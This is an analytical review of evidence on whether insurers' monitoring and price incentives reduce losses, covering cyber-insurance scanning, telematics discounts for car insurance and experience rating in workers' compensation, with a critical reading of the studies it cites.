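An outside scan examines the parts of a customer's network that anyone on the internet can reach. The insurer, or a company it hires, finds the customer's internet addresses and records which services are open at each one, what software they run, how old it is and whether it has known flaws. The scan requires no password or site visit, so the insurer can repeat it all year.

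Some signs of security problems inside the network are also visible from outside. Bitsight, a company that sells security ratings, looks for machines that send spam or communicate with criminals' servers, and estimates from web traffic whether employees' browsers and phones are up to date. Scanners can't detect everything inside the network, however.

| What the insurer wants to know | What an outside scan can show |
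|---|---|
| Does the firm patch its software quickly? | A good deal, for machines that face the internet |
| Has malicious software infected its machines? | Sometimes, if they send out suspicious traffic |
| Do administrators need a second proof of identity on an internal server? | Nothing |
| Has the firm ever restored its files from a backup? | Nothing |

The third row describes the problem Travelers said it found. ICS had protected its firewall, the outward-facing part of its network, so a scan might even have made the company look more secure than it was.

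Seymour and Woods call this a streetlight effect, after the man who looks for his keys under the lamp because that is where he can see. They suggest getting data directly from technology vendors so that insurers can observe more. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes insurers already doing this through partnerships with cloud companies, which hold many of their customers' security settings and can report on them.

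For the flaws it covers, scanning lets the insurer find problems such as an unpatched server without waiting for a claim, which is rare. Because detection is so likely, the penalty can be mild, such as losing the discount until the customer installs the patch. A scan is also harder to pass with paperwork. A firm could try to block the scanner's address or deny that a server belongs to it, but the straightforward way to clear a flagged server is to fix or disconnect it, and either reduces the risk.

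The scores also have some relation to real attacks. Bitsight's *Make better cybersecurity decisions with trusted data analytics* reports a 2022 study in which Marsh McLennan compared Bitsight's data on 365,000 organisations with its own records of attacks from 2018 to 2021. The study counted attacks that led to a claim or a notice to an insurer. Bitsight's overall rating and 13 of its narrower measures had a statistically significant correlation with attacks. Of the narrower measures, patching speed had the strongest correlation, followed by how up to date the firm's computers and phones were.

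Bitsight, which sells the ratings, published these results, but Marsh McLennan did the analysis and did not share its attack records with Bitsight. The report ranks the 14 measures but gives no effect sizes, so an insurer can't use it to work out how large a discount a better score deserves. As with the questionnaires, a firm that patches quickly may also be well run in other ways that lower its risk.

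Bitsight advises firms to concentrate on the 14 measures when they negotiate with insurers. It says that insurers who use its data write more than half of the world's cyber premiums, so the advice is sensible for a firm buying cover. Following the advice could still be bad for security if the firm pays for those measures by spending less on something no scanner can detect, such as backups.

### Do alerts lead to repairs?

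A scan can prevent an attack only if somebody acts on the results. Coalition, Seymour's employer, monitors all its customers continuously. When a researcher announces a flaw in a popular product, the insurer can search its scans for customers who use that product, warn them, help them install the patch and scan again to check whether they did. It has to act quickly because ransomware gangs also search for companies that use the product.

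Alerting customers to security flaws is a plausible way to prevent attacks, and probably the best one cyber insurers have. It is unknown how many attacks this prevents. Coalition's customers with an unresolved critical flaw claim more often, but firms that ignore an insurer's email may also be careless in other ways that lead to claims. None of the claims studies that Seymour and Woods list measures the effect of sending the alert.

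An insurer could test whether phone calls lead more customers to patch while still warning everyone. It could email every affected customer, telephone a random half of them as well, and scan both groups a week later. Showing that the calls also reduced attacks would take far more customers, for the same reason as in a trial of discounts.

### Do insurers that check have fewer claims?

Trout and colleagues try to answer this from insurers' accounts. They use the loss ratio, which is claims and related costs divided by premiums over the same period. Among the 20 largest US cyber insurers, the quarter with the lowest loss ratios averaged 29% from 2018 to 2024. The gap between the best quarter and the worst was 53 percentage points in 2019 and grew to 74 points in 2020, as ransomware attacks surged. Trout and colleagues conclude that better underwriting and help with security lead to fewer and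 smaller claims. (Trout and two of the others work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance along with a safety standard.)

The best quarter is the five insurers with the lowest loss ratios that year, so there would be a gap even if all 20 were equally good. Suppose 20 identical insurers each have $50 million in premiums and expect 100 claims a year averaging $250,000, for an expected loss ratio of 50%. Cyber claims vary widely in size, and if their standard deviation is four times their average, luck alone will typically move an insurer's loss ratio by about 21 points in either direction. The five luckiest insurers would then have loss ratios roughly 50 points lower than the five unluckiest.

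If the number of claims doubled, as it might in a wave of ransomware, and premiums stayed the same, the gap between these identical insurers would grow to about 71 points. These figures are invented. Real insurers surely do differ, but neither the size of the gap between them nor its growth in 2020 is evidence of that.

The evidence would be stronger if the same insurers stayed at the top each year. If luck decided everything, an insurer in the top quartile one year would have about a one-in-four chance of being there the next. Trout and colleagues show only the average for each quartile in each year, so the top quartile could be the same five companies throughout or a different five every year. They name two specialists, Corvus and Beazley, that sell security services with their policies and report low loss ratios. These examples help, but a reader would also need to know whether other insurers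 offered similar services and did badly.

Even a lasting difference in loss ratios could come from price. Two insurers with identical customers and $10 million each in claims will have loss ratios of 50% and 33% if one charges $20 million and the other $30 million. Trout and colleagues attribute the later narrowing of the gap to rising premiums. They argue that accurate pricing can't account for all of the variation, but they don't adjust for pricing, customers' size and industry, or how much of each loss the customer pays first.

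They also credit "disciplined risk selection" alongside required controls and security advice. An insurer that turns away badly protected firms will have fewer claims, but those firms will be just as easy to attack as before. A loss ratio combines this sorting effect with prevention. Following the same firms from before their insurer began scanning, as with the warehouses, would better separate the two. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars generally doubt that cyber insurance has reduced harm, partly because insured victims may encourage criminals to attack.

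### Insured losses in Germany

Trout and colleagues add a comparison from Germany, where losses to insured firms rose by about 70% over four years while losses across the economy rose by 250%. Their source is Allianz Commercial's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025), a report by an insurer that sells cyber cover, though they describe it as a survey of German businesses. Allianz attributes the 70% to unnamed "insurance industry figures", and the only source it cites for the comparison is a survey by Bitkom, a German industry association.

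The two percentages probably measure different things. Bitkom surveyed about 1,000 companies on their losses, and its 2024 total of €267 billion covered cybercrime "and other acts of sabotage", according to Insurance Journal (2024). If the insured figure means what insurers paid, policy limits alone could produce a gap. For example, if the cost of a breach rises from €1 million to €3.5 million, the loss grows by 250%, but an insurer whose policy has a €1.7 million limit pays only 70% more.

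German firms with cyber insurance are also an unusual group. In *Cyberabwehr stärken, Stabilität sichern* ("Strengthen cyber defence, secure stability"), the German insurers' association GDV estimates that only about 5% of German companies have it, and that two-thirds are too poorly protected to get it easily. Allianz's head of cyber insurance for North America says companies that buy it "tend to be risk aware". Allianz also attributes part of the gap to the controls that insurers require and the advice they give. That may be right, but the comparison can't show how much of the gap they explain.

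GDV makes a similar comparison. In surveys, about 20% of companies say they have been victims of a cyberattack, while only 3% of insured companies were affected in each recent year. GDV attributes the difference to insurers' security requirements and training, but it doesn't say what period the 20% covers. At 3% a year, about 19% of companies would suffer at least one attack in seven years, so if the surveyed companies were thinking back that far, the two rates may hardly differ.

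Even if insured firms really have become harder to attack, some of the attackers will have gone elsewhere. Allianz reports that the number of its claims above €1 million fell by about 30% in the first half of 2025, and that ransomware gangs were moving towards smaller and less protected companies. Its head of cyber claims said that incident responders were very busy, mostly with "uninsured and smaller companies". Each attack that moves from an insured firm to an uninsured one improves the insurers' figures and widens the gap in attack rates between the two groups without reducing the number of victims.

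## Car insurance discounts for monitored driving

Car insurers can record almost every trip a customer makes, whereas cyber insurers can scan only the outside of a customer's network. Telematics uses a plug-in device, a phone or the car itself to record how someone drives. By 2023 nearly one in five US drivers had joined an insurance programme that uses it, according to a survey cited in *A Randomized Field Trial of Smartphone-Based Feedback Designed to Encourage Safe Driving* (Ebert, McDonald and colleagues, 2025). Large insurers also have data on enough drivers and crashes to show whether monitoring changes the number of claims.

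### From sign-up to renewal price

The large US insurer that Jin and Vasserman studied offered monitoring only to new customers. Customers decided whether to join before seeing the prices for different levels of cover, and those who joined received a discount averaging 4.6% just for doing so. The insurer mailed them a small device to plug into their car, and for up to six months it recorded mileage, speed, time of day and harsh braking. The device beeped when the driver did something that would count against them. The insurer also sent reminders and put details of each trip online.

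The insurer then reduced 100 to 150 days of driving to a single score, which it used to set the renewal price. The average participant got 7% off at renewal, though a bad score could bring a surcharge. The average six-month premium of $632 would fall to $603 during monitoring and $588 for each six months afterwards. Customers kept the renewal discount for as long as they stayed with the insurer, even though the monitoring had ended.

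Many programmes now monitor driving with a phone instead of a separate device. *Can Telematics Improve Driving Style?* (Cevolini, Morotti and colleagues, 2024) describes a European insurer's app that gives each trip four scores. The first depends on how often the driver unlocks the phone per kilometre, and the second on for how long and by how much the car exceeds the speed limit. The third counts harsh braking, sharp cornering and other risky manoeuvres per kilometre. The fourth depends on time spent driving at night, in the rush hour or on urban roads, so a careful driver who works nights will score badly on it. The insurer decides how to weight the scores.

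Customers usually know roughly which driving behaviors count, but not how much each one counts. Consumers' Checkbook found that many insurers' websites didn't define hard braking or distracted driving. Progressive, an early US provider, defines a hard brake as slowing by at least 8 miles per hour in one second, according to Reimers and Shiller (2018), in *Welfare Implications of Proprietary Data Collection*.

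### Claims during and after monitoring

Jin and Vasserman had records of more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016. They used only policies with one driver and one car, so the person making the claims was normally the one driving. They counted liability claims, which arise when a driver is at least partly at fault in an accident involving someone else. Such accidents are hard to hide because the other party usually wants compensation, so a fall in claims is unlikely to be just a fall in reporting.

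To isolate the effect of monitoring, Jin and Vasserman compared the change in claims when it stopped with the change over the same 18 months among customers who had no device. Their main comparison covered about 756,000 drivers. Before any adjustment for differences between the two groups, their estimates imply these claim rates:

| Liability claims per 1,000 drivers in six months | First six months | Following year |
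|---|---|---|
| Drivers who completed monitoring in the first six months | 32 | 39 |
| Drivers without monitoring | 45 | 44 |

The monitored drivers' rate rose by 7 claims per 1,000 drivers when monitoring stopped, while the other drivers' rate fell by 1. After adjusting for factors such as age, vehicle, driving record and level of cover, Jin and Vasserman estimated the difference at 9 claims per 1,000 drivers, or 23% of the monitored drivers' rate after monitoring stopped. The headline figure of 30% is an estimate for a full six months of monitoring, because the average participant had the device for only 142 days.

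The table also shows the sorting effect. Once the devices were gone, the formerly monitored drivers still had about 5 fewer claims per 1,000 than the others. Jin and Vasserman attribute this gap to safer drivers having signed up. Monitoring could instead have taught people lasting good habits, but a test that used old speeding violations found no clear sign of learning. Claims from before the drivers became customers would have settled the question, but the insurer had none.

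Dropouts could bias the result. About 27% of the drivers who started monitoring never finished, and nearly all of them left during a two-month grace period in which the insurer told them what discount to expect. The drivers who stayed may have been those who already knew they were doing well. Jin and Vasserman repeated the analysis with everyone who had started, and the estimated effect per day of monitoring was larger, so dropouts probably don't explain the result.

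All the monitored drivers were volunteers, though. People who refuse monitoring may be less able or less willing to change how they drive, and Jin and Vasserman expect the average driver would improve by less than 30%.

### After the device comes out

Claims stayed lower only while drivers were monitored. They rose in the six months after monitoring ended, and then the two groups followed the same trend. An insurer that gives a permanent discount for a few months of careful driving therefore gets the prevention effect only during those months.

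The insurer can still profit from the permanent discount because the score still predicts who is safe after monitoring ends. A driver whose score was one standard deviation worse than average had 29% more claims in the six months after monitoring. The best-scoring fifth of participants had about 60% fewer claims in that period than unmonitored drivers, and the worst-scoring fifth had about 40% more.

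Reimers and Shiller use a simple model to explain when an insurer would leave the monitoring device in the car. Suppose an insurer has already identified a safe driver who could be even safer with some effort. Let *A* be the accident costs that the effort would save each year, and *r* the smallest discount that would persuade the driver to make it. Another year of monitoring saves the insurer *A* and costs it *r*, so it is worthwhile only if *r* is less than *A*. If careful driving would save $100 but the driver wants a $150 discount, the insurer does better to take the device back and use what it has already learned.

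On this account, temporary monitoring suits an insurer that cares more about finding safe drivers than about making drivers safer. A crash can also injure other road users and cost their insurers money. The driver and the driver's insurer bear only part of that harm, so the insurer's calculation leaves some of it out. Reimers and Shiller conclude that insurers may monitor too little.

Monitoring is still usually temporary, and Ebert and colleagues describe a typical US programme as lasting three to six months. The nearest evidence on longer monitoring comes from company vehicles. In an experiment by Wouters and Bos that Cevolini and colleagues summarise, accidents fell by 20% over 12 months in vehicles with recorders, though the fall was statistically significant in only some fleets. An employer can reprimand or sack a driver, so an insurer's discount might not have the same effect.

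### Who signs up and who gains

Only about 10% to 20% of the new customers in Jin and Vasserman's data completed monitoring. Jin and Vasserman estimate from customers' choices that the average driver would need $93 to accept it, which is more than the $73 that the average discounts save in the first year in the example above. The $93 covers loss of privacy, the bother of installing the device and the effort of driving carefully, which they could not separate with their data. Riskier drivers also disliked monitoring more than safer ones did, so the people whose crashes would be most worth preventing were the least likely to join.

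Low take-up limits how many claims the programme can prevent. If 15% of new customers complete monitoring and have 9 fewer claims per 1,000 monitored customers, the insurer avoids only about 1.4 claims per 1,000 new customers, or 3% of the total. This reduction ends after six months unless the insurer monitors those customers again.

Jin and Vasserman also estimated that, compared with a market without monitoring, the programme produced a total gain of $13.30 a year per driver, counting those who never signed up. Drivers gained $11.60 and the insurer's profit rose by $7.90, while rival insurers, which lost some of their safer customers, were $6.20 worse off. When Jin and Vasserman removed the improvement in driving from their model, the total gain fell to $4.80. So most of the benefit came from preventing accidents, and the rest from things like fairer prices for safe drivers.

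NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021) also reports that the insurer could raise the total gain from about $13 to about $21 per driver by paying people more to join and less for a good score, because more people would accept monitoring. But this estimate is based on the assumption that monitoring reduces a driver's risk by the same amount however large the reward for a good score. If people drive less carefully when the reward shrinks, the gain will be smaller than $21.

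### Hard braking and mileage

Insurance claims show that monitored drivers had fewer accidents, but not what they did differently. *Sensor Data, Privacy, and Behavioral Tracking* (Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu, 2017) uses daily recordings from 40,527 drivers who joined a major US insurer's monitoring programme between 2012 and 2014. These drivers made up 30% of the 135,540 new customers in the data. The device stayed in the car for up to 26 weeks. After 75 days, the insurer told drivers what discount they had earned so far. The permanent discount averaged 12%.

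Over the 26 weeks, the average driving score rose by about 9% and hard braking fell by 21%, but mileage didn't change. Soleymanian and colleagues point out that braking more gently is much easier than finding another way to get to work.

The raw averages exaggerate the improvement because about 35% of participants left early. Many removed the device just after learning their provisional discount, and those drivers tended to have worse scores. Soleymanian and colleagues therefore also compared each driver's later braking with that driver's first week. They estimated that hard brakes fell by 0.61 a day by week 26. The first-week averages in the paper are all close to four a day or higher, so this is a fall of at most about 15%, and the headline figure of 21% may be somewhat too high.

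The first week is also a poor baseline. Drivers may have become more careful as soon as they plugged the device in, in which case the study misses part of the effect. They may also have spent that week learning what made it beep. More than half of the eventual rise in the score came by the second week, which suggests that drivers adjusted quickly to the device. Nobody recorded how they drove before installing it or after removing it.

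Some evidence suggests that drivers improved more when the discount was worth more. The discount was a percentage of the premium, so it was worth more in states with expensive insurance. Average premiums were 28% higher in the four states where each driver's own insurer pays for injuries regardless of fault, and scores there rose by 5.7 points, compared with 4.6 in the other eleven. Soleymanian and colleagues interpret this as a response to the larger reward. However, the comparison rests on only four states, which may also differ from the others in traffic or policing.

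### An app without a reward

Cevolini and colleagues studied an insurer that gave its customers scores but no financial reward. They followed 498 new customers in a western European country for up to 35 weeks, with no comparison group. Only 212 had at least eight weeks of scores, the minimum for estimating a trend.

Of those 212 drivers, 30 improved, 42 got worse, 12 hardly changed and 128 showed no clear trend. The researchers used a lenient statistical test. Even if the app did nothing, about 21 drivers would appear to improve by chance and about 21 would appear to get worse, so 30 improvers is not many more than expected.

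Among drivers with a clear trend, 12 of the 16 who started in the worst quarter improved, while 14 of the 20 who started in the best quarter got worse. Ranking people by a single week produces this pattern, because some of the worst had an unusually bad first week, some of the best had an unusually good one, and both groups later drifted back towards their normal driving. The improvement among the worst drivers therefore doesn't show that they benefited.

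Customers also paid little attention to the app, spending a median of 12 seconds a week on it. Cevolini and colleagues describe a similar problem in an earlier study. Farmer and colleagues monitored 85 teenage drivers for 24 weeks and posted the results on a website for parents, but the parents rarely visited it and the teenagers' driving didn't change significantly.

### Fatal accidents across states

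Reimers and Shiller tested whether monitoring programmes reduced accidents across whole states. Five large US insurers launched these programmes in different states at different times, mostly between 2008 and 2014. If monitoring prevents accidents, a state should have fewer of them after a launch than states that don't have a programme yet. Reimers and Shiller used official counts of vehicles in fatal accidents from 1994 to 2014, and adjusted for the number of registered vehicles and for national trends.

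Each additional programme was associated with 1.6% fewer vehicles in fatal accidents, with the fall concentrated in the first three years after a launch. The study also used each vehicle's state of registration to try to rule out better roads or policing as the cause. An Alabama insurance programme might protect an Alabama driver even in Texas, where a new motorway barrier in Alabama can't help. The early fall remained after allowing for changes in safety in the state where each accident happened.

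The size of the effect is hard to believe. The average state had 2.88 programmes in 2014, which implies 4.6% fewer vehicles in fatal accidents. Surveys suggested that about 9% of drivers were enrolled, so Reimers and Shiller calculate that enrolment roughly halved a driver's risk of a fatal accident. But Jin and Vasserman cite an industry estimate that monitored policies made up less than 4% of the market that year. If that estimate is right, even preventing every fatal accident among participants would not produce a 4.6% drop.

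The launch dates are also doubtful. Jin and Vasserman checked the dates in the version that Reimers and Shiller published in 2019 as *The Impacts of Telematics on Competition and Consumer Behavior in Insurance* against their insurer's records. For that insurer's programme, the published dates were up to four years too early in some states, largely because the insurer had run trials before the launch. An error of that size could seriously distort a result about the first three years. The comparison of claims during and after monitoring is much better evidence.

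### Randomised trials of feedback and payment

Drivers in an insurance programme know they are being watched, get feedback and can earn money. Randomised trials can separate the effects of these influences. In a 2011 experiment by Bolderdijk, Knockaert and colleagues, young drivers could earn a discount by keeping to the speed limit and could follow their progress on a website. According to Cevolini and colleagues, the roughly 150 drivers offered the discount sped slightly but significantly less, and their speeding rose again when the payments ended.

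*Feedback and Financial Incentives for Reducing Cell Phone Use While Driving*, published in 2024, tested feedback and rewards separately and together on customers of Progressive's monitoring programme. Neither weekly messages comparing drivers with other people nor a reward at the end of the trial had an effect alone, but together they reduced handheld phone use by 15%. When the researchers paid more often and presented the payments as money the driver could lose, the reduction was 21%, though the difference between the two results could be due to chance. Doubling the money did not reduce phone use further. Payments in the most successful group averaged only $26 per participant.

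A second trial, reported in *A randomized trial of behavioral interventions yielding sustained reductions in distracted driving* (2024), recruited 1,653 customers of the same programme who had held a phone for at least two minutes per hour of driving. The researchers assigned each driver to one of five groups for ten weeks. Games and competition with other drivers reduced handheld use by 20%, and adding modest payments raised the reduction to 28%, according to CHIBE's *5 ways behavioral economics can help promote safe driving*. The reductions continued after the games and payments ended.

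The 2025 trial by Ebert and colleagues, which recruited drivers across the US through social media, is the closest imitation of an ordinary insurance programme. A phone app recorded everyone's driving for six weeks before the trial began. For the next 12 weeks, some of the 1,449 drivers received weekly feedback by text message and could earn up to $100 for driving safely, while the control group used the same app without feedback or money. Compared with the control group, the drivers offered feedback and money reduced speeding by 11% to 13%, hard braking by 16% to 21% and rapid acceleration by 16% to 25%.

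Because the app recorded the control group too, the result measures only the effect of feedback and money. Any effect of being watched would be additional. Handheld phone use did not fall, although earlier trials had succeeded in reducing it. Those trials focused on phones, but that focus may not explain their success, since asking drivers to work on one behaviour at a time had no significant effect in the 2025 trial. Another possible explanation is that the second phone trial recruited only heavy users, who had more room to improve.

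Ebert and colleagues found that the improvements persisted for six weeks after the payments stopped, which they suggest lessens the concern that drivers behave only while monitored. However, the app had to keep recording during those six weeks to measure their driving, so the trial can't show whether the improvements outlast the monitoring. Jin and Vasserman could test this because an insurer still receives claims from drivers it no longer monitors, and in their data the improvement disappeared.

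### Does a better score mean fewer crashes?

Drivers with better scores have fewer crashes. Progressive found that drivers who braked hard more than eight times in 500 miles were 73% more likely to have an accident, according to Reimers and Shiller. Reimers and Shiller also reproduce figures from a 2014 Progressive filing, which show a loss ratio of 31% for the group with the safest scores, compared with 57% for the whole programme and about 64% for the industry. The safest drivers were therefore the most profitable, even after the largest discounts.

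A driver who raises a bad score may not become safer to the same extent. Hard braking often means the driver was too close to the car in front or wasn't looking. Drivers who respond by leaving more room will brake more gently and probably crash less. But drivers can also raise their scores by pressing the pedal more softly while still following too closely, and they may then hit the car in front.

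Speeding and phone use are more directly connected to harm than braking is. Ebert and colleagues cite estimates that speeding is a factor in 28% of fatal crashes and that handheld phone use makes a crash 2 to 12 times as likely. An insurer that wants to prevent crashes should probably give speeding and phone use more weight than braking, even if braking predicts claims just as well.

Estimates of the crashes prevented can still be too optimistic. According to CHIBE, researchers on the second phone trial suggested that a 28% fall in handheld use could prevent 16,000 of the roughly 60,000 US crashes that phone distraction causes each year. This estimate assumes that every driver would respond like the trial's volunteers and that crashes would fall in proportion to time spent on the phone.

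Jin and Vasserman provide the best evidence that the improvement is real, because they measured claims rather than a score. They did not establish which change in driving caused it. If the drivers Soleymanian and colleagues studied were typical, people didn't gradually cut their mileage, though nobody knows whether they started driving less on the first day.

Crashes are the right outcome to measure, but few trials do so because crashes are rare. A trial would need about 13,000 drivers to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 39 to 30 claims per 1,000 drivers in six months. That is roughly nine times as many drivers as Ebert and colleagues had. *FEEDBACK trial* (Stevenson, Mortimer and colleagues, 2023) describes the design of an Australian trial of feedback and payment with road crashes as the outcome.

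### Raising the score without driving better

Some ways of raising a score make driving more dangerous. Experts at Consumer Reports warned that a driver might roll through a stop sign to avoid a penalty for hard braking, according to Consumers' Checkbook. Their warning was a judgement about the incentive and doesn't show how many drivers do this. Progressive admits that its technology can't recognise defensive driving, such as braking suddenly for a pedestrian.

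Another weakness of scores that count events per kilometre is that drivers can improve them by driving extra distance on easy roads. A driver with six harsh manoeuvres in 100 kilometres of city traffic can halve the rate by adding 100 kilometres of empty motorway, despite having made just as many harsh manoeuvres and spent more time on the road.

Drivers can also hide a trip from a phone app by leaving the phone at home, although they then cannot use it while driving. An app can mistake a passenger for a driver, and if it lets users mark trips they took as passengers, the insurer is again relying on the customer's word. GEICO, another large US insurer, warns customers that its app cannot tell who is using the phone during a trip. None of these studies measured how often drivers leave the phone behind or mark themselves as passengers, so the scale of the problem is unknown.

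To hide risky trips from a plug-in device, a driver would have to unplug it or borrow another car. Indirect evidence suggests that this was not widespread. If drivers had learned to unplug the device before their riskiest trips, recorded mileage should have fallen over time, but Soleymanian and colleagues found that it stayed at about 27 miles a day. That is nearly 10,000 miles a year, a plausible total if the device recorded most of a car's trips. In Jin and Vasserman's data, scores also still predicted claims after monitoring ended, and they would have predicted them less well if many drivers had faked their scores.

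Neither finding answers the question for phones, which are easier to leave behind. An insurer could compare the distance the app recorded with the car's odometer reading. If the car travelled 10,000 miles in a year and the app recorded 6,000, the insurer would know that 4,000 were missing, but not whether the customer hid them or lent the car to someone else.

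## Workers' compensation premiums tied to injury claims

Workers' compensation pays for the medical treatment of employees hurt at work, replaces part of their lost wages and supports the families of those killed. Employers pay premiums to insurers in most US states and to a public board in each Canadian province. Employers have much more influence over whether an injured employee claims than drivers have over the people they hit, because the employee may fear for their job.

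### From claims to premium

Experience rating means setting an employer's premium partly by its own past claims. The insurer multiplies the employer's payroll by a base rate for the industry, then by a modifier that reflects those claims. A metal workshop with a payroll of $1 million and a base rate of $4 per $100 of payroll starts from a premium of $40,000 a year. A modifier of 0.85 lowers the premium to $34,000, and a modifier of 1.20 raises it to $48,000.

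A modifier below 1 means that the employer's claims cost less than insurers expect from a firm of its size and industry. US plans usually count three years of claims and leave out the most recent year, because the cost of an injury takes time to become clear. They also split each claim at a threshold. The part below it is the primary loss, which counts in full, and the part above is the excess loss, which counts for less. The formula that North Carolina's rate bureau, NCRB, sets out simplifies to:

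modifier = (actual primary + ballast + *W* × actual excess + (1 − *W*) × expected excess) ÷ (expected primary + ballast + expected excess)

*W* is a weight between zero and one, and the ballast is a fixed amount that keeps the modifier close to 1. Both come from a table based on the employer's expected losses.

Suppose the workshop's expected losses over three years are $24,000 primary and $36,000 excess, with a threshold of $12,000, a weight of 0.10 and a ballast of $40,000 (all invented figures). One claim of $18,000 gives a modifier of 0.85. Three claims of $24,000 and one of $8,000, totalling $80,000, give 1.20, but a single claim of $80,000 gives only 0.91. The formula penalises frequent claims more than large ones because a firm with many accidents is probably dangerous, while one terrible accident may just be bad luck.

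This design makes small claims expensive to report. If the workshop with four claims had kept the $8,000 one off its record, its modifier would have been 1.12, and it would have saved $3,200 a year for three years. The total, $9,600, is more than the claim itself. Since 2017, California's formula has left out the part of each claim above the employer's threshold, and the lowest thresholds are $4,500, according to WCIRB, the state's rating bureau. For an employer with that threshold, a $5,000 injury raises the premium as much as a $500,000 one.

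*Experience Rating Workers' Compensation Insurance* (Neuhauser, Mendeloff and Seabury, 2012) gives an example in which one $3,700 claim adds $12,000 to a small employer's premiums over three years. The paper's figures for small employers' typical premium and range of modifiers imply an increase of at most about $7,700, which is still about twice the cost of the claim.

### Why small firms' records count for less

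An employer with average safety that expects one claim in three years has a 37% chance of having none by luck. An employer that expects 20 has almost no chance of a clean record unless it is unusually safe. Washington L&I, the state agency that sets premiums there, makes the same point with baseball. A hitter who succeeds a quarter of the time has a 17% chance of succeeding in at least half of six attempts, so six attempts reveal little about the hitter's skill.

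Insurers therefore give each record a weight called credibility. If an employer's credibility is 20%, the insurer blends 20% of its actual losses with 80% of its expected losses. In the formula above, a small firm has a low *W* and a ballast that is large compared with its expected losses. Many plans leave out the smallest firms. California compares the losses it expects from an employer's payroll and type of work with an eligibility threshold, which it raised from $10,200 to $10,400 in 2024 (WCIRB, *September 1, 2024 Revisions to the California Workers' Compensation Experience Rating Plan*, 2024). Washington has no such threshold.

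A modifier can affect more than the premium. Some construction projects accept bids only from firms whose modifier is below a set level, and in California a modifier of 1.25 or more may trigger a safety inspection. The National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), a group of US state legislators, devotes a section of its draft *Experience Rating Modification Model Act* (2025) to the use of modifiers in bidding.

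### California employers

Employers just above and just below the size threshold for receiving a modifier should be similar, so researchers can usefully compare them. In *Does Experience Rating Help Keep Workers Safe?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) compared 5,309 California employers that had just received their first modifier with 2,644 that remained slightly too small for one. In the first year, the number of claims relative to payroll fell 17% more among the newly rated employers, and claims that involved time off work fell 36% more.

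Neither result is statistically significant. The standard error in the report's appendix implies that the true effect on all claims could plausibly be anything from a 41% fall to a 17% rise. WCIRB, where Zhang and colleagues work, announced the estimated 17% fall in a press release without mentioning this uncertainty (WCIRB, 2023). The two groups also differed more than the design suggests. During the four years of the study, 72% of the unrated employers had no claims, compared with 56% of the newly rated ones.

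In the same report, Zhang and colleagues found a much stronger result when they compared 14,757 employers whose modifier rose from below 1 to above it, by an average of 0.34, with 226,177 other rated employers. The claim rate of the newly surcharged employers fell 3% more in the first year and 8% more by the third. For claims with time off work, the difference reached 11%. All the differences in the overall claim rate were statistically significant.

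An employer's modifier usually rises after an unusually bad year, and a better year tends to follow whatever the employer does. Employers in the surcharge group had 200 claims per $100 million of payroll in their bad year and 121 in the next, before the new modifier took effect. Zhang and colleagues avoided counting this drop as a benefit by measuring the change from the second figure, which was not used to set the modifier. But some bad spells last longer than a year. If a firm hired several inexperienced workers who had many accidents for two or three years, its claims would have kept falling as they learned, even if its premium had not changed. Some of the 8% could come from recoveries like this.

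The employers with the most to lose seem to have responded most. Construction firms had a 15% larger fall by the third year, and Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because modifiers affect their eligibility for projects. Among small employers, the average fall was only about 2% and not statistically significant. This is hard to reconcile with the headline figure of 17%, because employers near the eligibility threshold are mostly small.

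Neuhauser and colleagues had already studied employers entering experience rating, using about 380,000 observations. They estimated that experience rating had reduced claim costs by 8% to 16% by the third year, depending on the statistical model. These figures come from a presentation in which some material is labeled preliminary. WorkCompCentral, a trade news site, later reported the reduction in losses as 6% to 9%.

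The researchers also found that, unless a rule required it, insurers gave small employers almost no financial reason to avoid claims. A single $10,000 claim raised a rated employer's price by about 16%, but an unrated employer's by about 0.5%.

### British Columbia's 1986 programme

British Columbia extended experience rating to nearly all of its employers between 1986 and 1988. The provincial board compared each firm's claim costs per dollar of payroll with its industry's. A firm whose costs were 20% below the industry's paid 20% less than the base rate. The board capped adjustments at about a third in either direction, so a firm with a base rate of $3 per $100 of payroll could pay from $2 to $4.

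Campolieti, Hyatt and Thomason (2006), in *Experience Rating, Work Injuries and Benefit Costs*, followed 4,293 firms from 1983 to 1992 that had no experience rating before the programme. After it began, the rate of claims changed as follows:

| Type of claim | Average yearly claims per 1,000 workers | Average cost per claim | Change in claim rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical care only | 60.5 | $83 | −8.3% |
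| Short-term disability | 64.4 | $1,807 | −8.5% |
| Long-term disability | 1.3 | $30,071 | +33.3% |
| All claims | 126.2 | $1,381 | −8.1% |

The study found no clear effect on deaths, which were too rare to measure well.

Total costs could have risen even though the number of claims fell by 8%, because long-term disability claims, though few, increased. At the average costs in the table, the extra long-term claims would cost about $13,000 a year per 1,000 workers, while the fall in minor claims would save about $10,400.

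The board counted only costs it had paid by the middle of the third year, so disability pensions it awarded later did not affect the employer's premium. It paid less than half of long-term disability costs in the first three years after an injury. Campolieti and colleagues suggest that employers responded by disputing long-term claims and concealing minor injuries. They also note that slow recovery or slow decisions by the board could have caused the delay.

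Nearly all the firms joined in the same year, so there was no similar group outside the programme for comparison. Campolieti and colleagues adjusted for unemployment, benefit levels and payroll growth, but any other change in the province in 1987 would affect their results, both the rise in long-term claims and the fall in minor ones.

### Ontario's rebates and surcharges

Ontario adjusted premiums after the year ended. The size of the adjustment depended on a rating factor, the share of any difference between actual and expected costs that the board passed on to the employer:

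rebate or surcharge = rating factor × (actual costs − expected costs)

An employer with expected costs of $100,000 and actual costs of $60,000 would get back $16,000 with a rating factor of 40%, or $36,000 with a factor of 90%.

Tompa, Hogg-Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *analysis of the experience-rating program in Ontario, Canada*, compared firms with different rating factors from 1998 to 2007. Their results imply these differences for a firm whose rating factor is a tenth higher, for example 55% instead of 50%:

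| Outcome, relative to the size of the workforce | Difference |
|---|---|
| All claims | Not significant |
| Claims with lost working time | −1.4% |
| Claims without lost working time | +0.4% |
| Days on benefits | −3.7% |
| Permanent impairments | Not significant |
| Permanent impairments without lost working time | +3.4% |
| Denied claims | +4.4% |

Firms with more money at stake had about as many claims as other firms, but fewer with recorded time off work. They also had more employees with a permanent impairment who had supposedly not missed a day. Tompa said in Canadian HR Reporter's *Is experience rating hurting prevention efforts?* that the pattern would suggest less severe injuries and less time off. The presentation itself interprets the rise in denied claims, and in impairments without lost time, as a possible sign that firms were managing costs.

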